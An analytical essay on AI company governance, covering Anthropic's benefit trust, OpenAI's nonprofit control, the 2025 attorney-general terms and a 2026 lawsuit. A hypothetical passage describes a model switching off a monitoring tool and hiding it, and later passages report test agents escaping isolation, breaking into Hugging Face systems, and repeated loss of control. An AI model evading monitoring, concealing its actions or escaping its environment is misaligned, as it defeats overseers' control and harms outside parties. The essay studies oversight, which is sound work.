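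The trustees have changed even more than the directors. The first five were Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Only Shah, the chair, remains. By January 2026 the only trustees were Shah, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced that month. Cuéllar later left to join the company. A trustee who might one day want a job at Anthropic is less independent than one who would not, even if neither owns its stock, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient with management as a trustee.

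Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, became a trustee in June. Anthropic described the Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, which left one seat vacant.

There is no public case of the Trust opposing Anthropic's management. The trustees may have settled disagreements in private, chosen directors who agree with the founders, or seen no reason to object. To find out, a researcher could start with a change Anthropic made in February 2026. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic relaxed a commitment to pause work on models it might classify as dangerous, and said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. The researcher could ask when the trustees heard of the change, what they advised, and whether the directors they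 had elected voted for it.

### The case that the Trust is too weak

Safety-minded critics' main objection, raised soon after the announcement, was that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule the Trust, and nobody outside the company knew how large a vote this required. The critics argued that the public evidence was consistent with the Trust being powerless, but did not claim to know that it was.

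One answer is that a power can be real even if it has legal and political limits. Overruling the trustees during a safety dispute would attract attention from journalists and regulators, and the trustees could resign in public protest. That would probably discourage an override over a minor disagreement, but it would matter less if the founders thought the company's survival was at stake. loops wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict how the Trust votes its stock.

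Mowshowitz objects instead that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust to take over only when enough of them have left. The trustees' backgrounds partly support his objection. Christiano, the best-known alignment researcher among the original trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and the four current trustees built their reputations in global health, national security, economics and physics. But the Trust's main job is to choose directors and replace them when necessary. Someone who has run an independent institution under political pressure, as Bernanke did, may be good at that, though he would need advice to judge whether a model's safety tests were adequate.

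### Fried and Reiter's opposite worry

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, agree that bodies like the Trust may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. They call the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' wishes. A mission such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that no company can tie a guardian's pay to achieving it. Without that incentive, and without investors who can replace them, guardians may harm both the company and the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

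In 2000, the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics. Unilever agreed to give the brand its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their successors. The independent directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

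In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Lawsuits and counterboycotts followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, although share prices can fall for many reasons. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt investors and brought about what they were trying to stop, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Sam Altman returned soon after the directors dismissed him in 2023, and most of those directors lost their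 seats.

The sample is small, with two failures in three cases, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The comparison also fits Anthropic less well than it fits OpenAI. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could announce a boycott themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only choose the people who vote on such decisions, and their purpose includes the stockholders' interests. The trustees also have some accountability, because stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the terms of the trust. Fried and Reiter consider a similar disaster much less likely at Anthropic.

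Their main reason is the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". They expect the threat of removal to keep the trustees and their directors reasonable, and think investors would be unlikely to use the failsafe if humanity were really in danger. But the two sides in such a dispute would disagree about whether the danger is real. A director who has seen worrying test results may think a delay is essential, while an investor who sees only the lost revenue may think it unreasonable. Fried also told Gioino that nobody has yet tested the arrangement, and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

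The safety-minded critics fear the override because it could make the Trust powerless, while Fried and Reiter welcome it because it restrains the trustees. But Fried and Reiter wrote in May, when they could still describe it as a power of the investors. If the founders and employees now control it, outside investors have lost much of the protection that made the structure seem tolerable to Fried and Reiter, and the Trust depends on the consent of the people it is supposed to check. The public offering still raised about $81 billion, at $83 a share, even though the company had warned investors that they would generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote.

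## The nonprofit that controls OpenAI

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI throughout its history. In 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power by firing the chief executive, but had to take him back within days. Anthropic's trustees have avoided this kind of open fight, or at least kept it private.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donations did not cover the cost of research, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit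 was entitled to everything above the cap. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, according to Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse, Microsoft promised jobs to all of them, and Altman returned on 22 November. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

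The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company could not work without its employees, whose skills rivals wanted, or the computing power that Microsoft supplied. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Employees also had money at stake, because after the dismissal investors began to pull out of deals to buy their shares and considered valuing the shares at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

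The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, though his conduct had not obliged them to remove him, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. If that is right, the episode shows that a board can lose a dispute with its chief executive, but it doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

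### "Amoral drift" and a reply

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers a general explanation. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments. A board that gives up profit for a good cause makes the company a takeover target for bidders who would put profit first, and many directors wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. The usual remedy is to take power away from stockholders.

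OpenAI and Anthropic did that, but they also gave valuable equity to employees and to the technology companies that supply them. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any stockholder does, and they have more power over the company, because employees can cripple it by leaving and suppliers by withholding computing power. The chapter therefore predicts that both companies will give profit more weight over time, and argues that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form probably would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023.

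It considers changing how companies pay employees and suppliers. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals. The company could also sell bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept its social promises, and use the money to pay suppliers. But safety is hard to measure, share awards usually run for about three years while some dangers may take longer to appear, and few investors want to buy such bonds.

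The theory fits November 2023 well, though the chapter says that its account of those days is partly speculation. It is less convincing as a prediction that every check will fail. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the whole company at once, whereas delaying one model for two months would hurt employees far less, so they would have less reason to revolt. Employees also do not always push for speed. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model over concerns that its researchers had raised.

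The chapter also cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. These companies have been fairly profitable, and some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to protect the mission, so whether a company drifts from its mission depends partly on how its governance is designed. Some outsiders also have power over OpenAI that does not depend on its employees or suppliers, as the company found when it tried to end the nonprofit's control.

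### What the attorneys general secured in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into an ordinary public benefit corporation and release it from the nonprofit's control. Its leaders said they needed the change to attract investment (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state. OpenAI then announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying fully with the law.

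The two offices agreed in October 2025 not to object to the revised plan. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware announcement contain largely the same commitments:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N stock in the company. This gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.
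- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
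- The Committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information it gets. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. This is a right to a warning, not a veto, but it leaves time to go to court.

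The Foundation also received 26% of the company's equity, then worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, published a *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that compares the result with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan.

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
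| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot tell how strong that incentive is.

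The Foundation can remove directors, but so can stockholders, by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation held 26% of the shares and voted against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would be needed to pass it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors would therefore find it hard to take over the board this way, but they could still punish individual directors by removing them.

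### A profitable model with a disputed safety finding

Suppose OpenAI expects a new model to earn $3 billion in its first three months. In 4 of 200 test runs, the model switched off a monitoring tool and hid what it had done. The testers think the model has learned to evade oversight, while the product team thinks the instructions were confusing. The company's thresholds allow the release, and finding out who is right would take two months.

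In an ordinary PBC, the directors would balance the $3 billion against the danger to the public and the company's stated public benefit. They could probably defend either choice in court. Only stockholders with large enough stakes could sue, and they would be more likely to complain about a delay than a release.

OpenAI's directors may not count the $3 billion as a benefit to stockholders and must consider only whether the release or the delay better serves the mission. This rules out the most obvious argument for the release, but a director could still argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that waiting would let a less careful rival take the lead. The mission is broad enough that directors can restate many commercial reasons in its terms, so the rule constrains them only as far as somebody is willing to question their reasoning.

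The Committee is supposed to do that. It could insist on the two months of tests even if every director of the company wanted to release the model. If the company released it anyway, it would breach its contract with the Foundation, which could sue the company or replace its directors.

If the Committee itself approved the release for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could step in, because they can enforce the duties that a nonprofit's directors owe to its mission. California's attorney general could also take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. The public still has no direct right to enforce the memorandum, which applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, but two elected officials can act on its behalf, which they could not do with an ordinary PBC.

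### The board and the Committee in the first year

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board and the Committee on 9 September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

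His appointment met the deadline for a second independent Foundation director with about six weeks to spare. The other is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the Committee. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a set of grades that campaigners published a year after the agreement, the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The nine include David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined in July.

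This overlap weakens the Foundation's main power. If the company ignored the Committee, the Foundation could dismiss the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people voting would be judging a board they sit on. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties. The training may help an honest director who is unsure which role she is acting in, but it does not make her an independent judge of her own decisions.

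The best evidence that the Committee uses its power comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is more than the public knows about any intervention by Anthropic's trustees. But OpenAI has not published which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or why the Committee wanted them. The Committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both delays may predate the new terms.

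In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week later, although staff had noticed suspicious activity beforehand. OpenAI said the Committee would oversee its investigation, but it has not said whether the Committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

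The incident happened during testing, before any release. The published terms let the Committee review safety in "model development and deployment", but they explicitly mention halting only releases. The September 2024 document that sets out the Committee's full powers is not public. Kolter's right to information may also have helped little, because it covers what the company shares with its board. If employees do not report a problem to the directors, he may not learn of it either.

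OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns and quoted the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's public explanation did not credit the Committee. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Committee demanded the delay, approved it or played no part.

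### How campaigners judge the first year

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, shortly before Christiano's appointment. The group's members are advocates, and Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the review, now represents groups suing OpenAI and other AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But of 20 commitments, the group rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, because it had found no sign to the contrary. It rated three as potentially breached: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors.

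The most specific complaint is about resources. The Committee's members work part-time, and the review found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny the Committee's role. Still, a part-time committee without its own staff must rely on the company's account of its models, a problem that internal audit is meant to solve.

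OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets the company's thresholds for releasing models but does not mention the Committee's power under the restructuring to halt a release. After the July incident, OpenAI promised to update the framework. In August, the company also said it was building more isolated testing environments and investing in closer monitoring (quoted in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

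The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also lists business deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. These deals matter because the memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its own members count as independent. The *Report Card* also says that OpenAI removed references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI has kept its promise to preserve the mission. These claims can both be true because the promise covers the mission as it stood when the restructuring took effect.

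Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal structure. Lévesque is a law professor, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published her work as a guest report in November. She points to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces the companies to keep raising money. That is a good reason to expect all three to behave similarly, but the delays Kolter described suggest that structure may still affect individual decisions. To find out how much, a researcher would need to know what those delays cost and whether the company would have delayed anyway.

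### California goes to court

The attorneys general of Delaware and California presented the 2025 terms as a success. Delaware's attorney general said the terms would ensure that the nonprofit's safety mission came first, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said that "safety will be prioritized", but a year later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing OpenAI.

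California's attorney general announced a formal investigation after the July incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety". It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its precautions and withheld information from investigators. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

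Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He could have brought such a case against a company with no nonprofit above it, and these laws do not require him to prove that the Foundation's directors failed in their duties. A victory would therefore not settle whether the company's directors considered only the mission, or whether the Committee did its job. The lawsuit could still produce evidence on both questions if it forces OpenAI to hand over internal records, as Musk's case produced Kolter's testimony.

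A stock market listing may be another test of the Foundation's control before then. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N rights and the Committee's contract will survive the listing. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N stock, but nine of the eleven directors making that decision would also sit on the board of the company going public. The attorneys general could challenge the decision.
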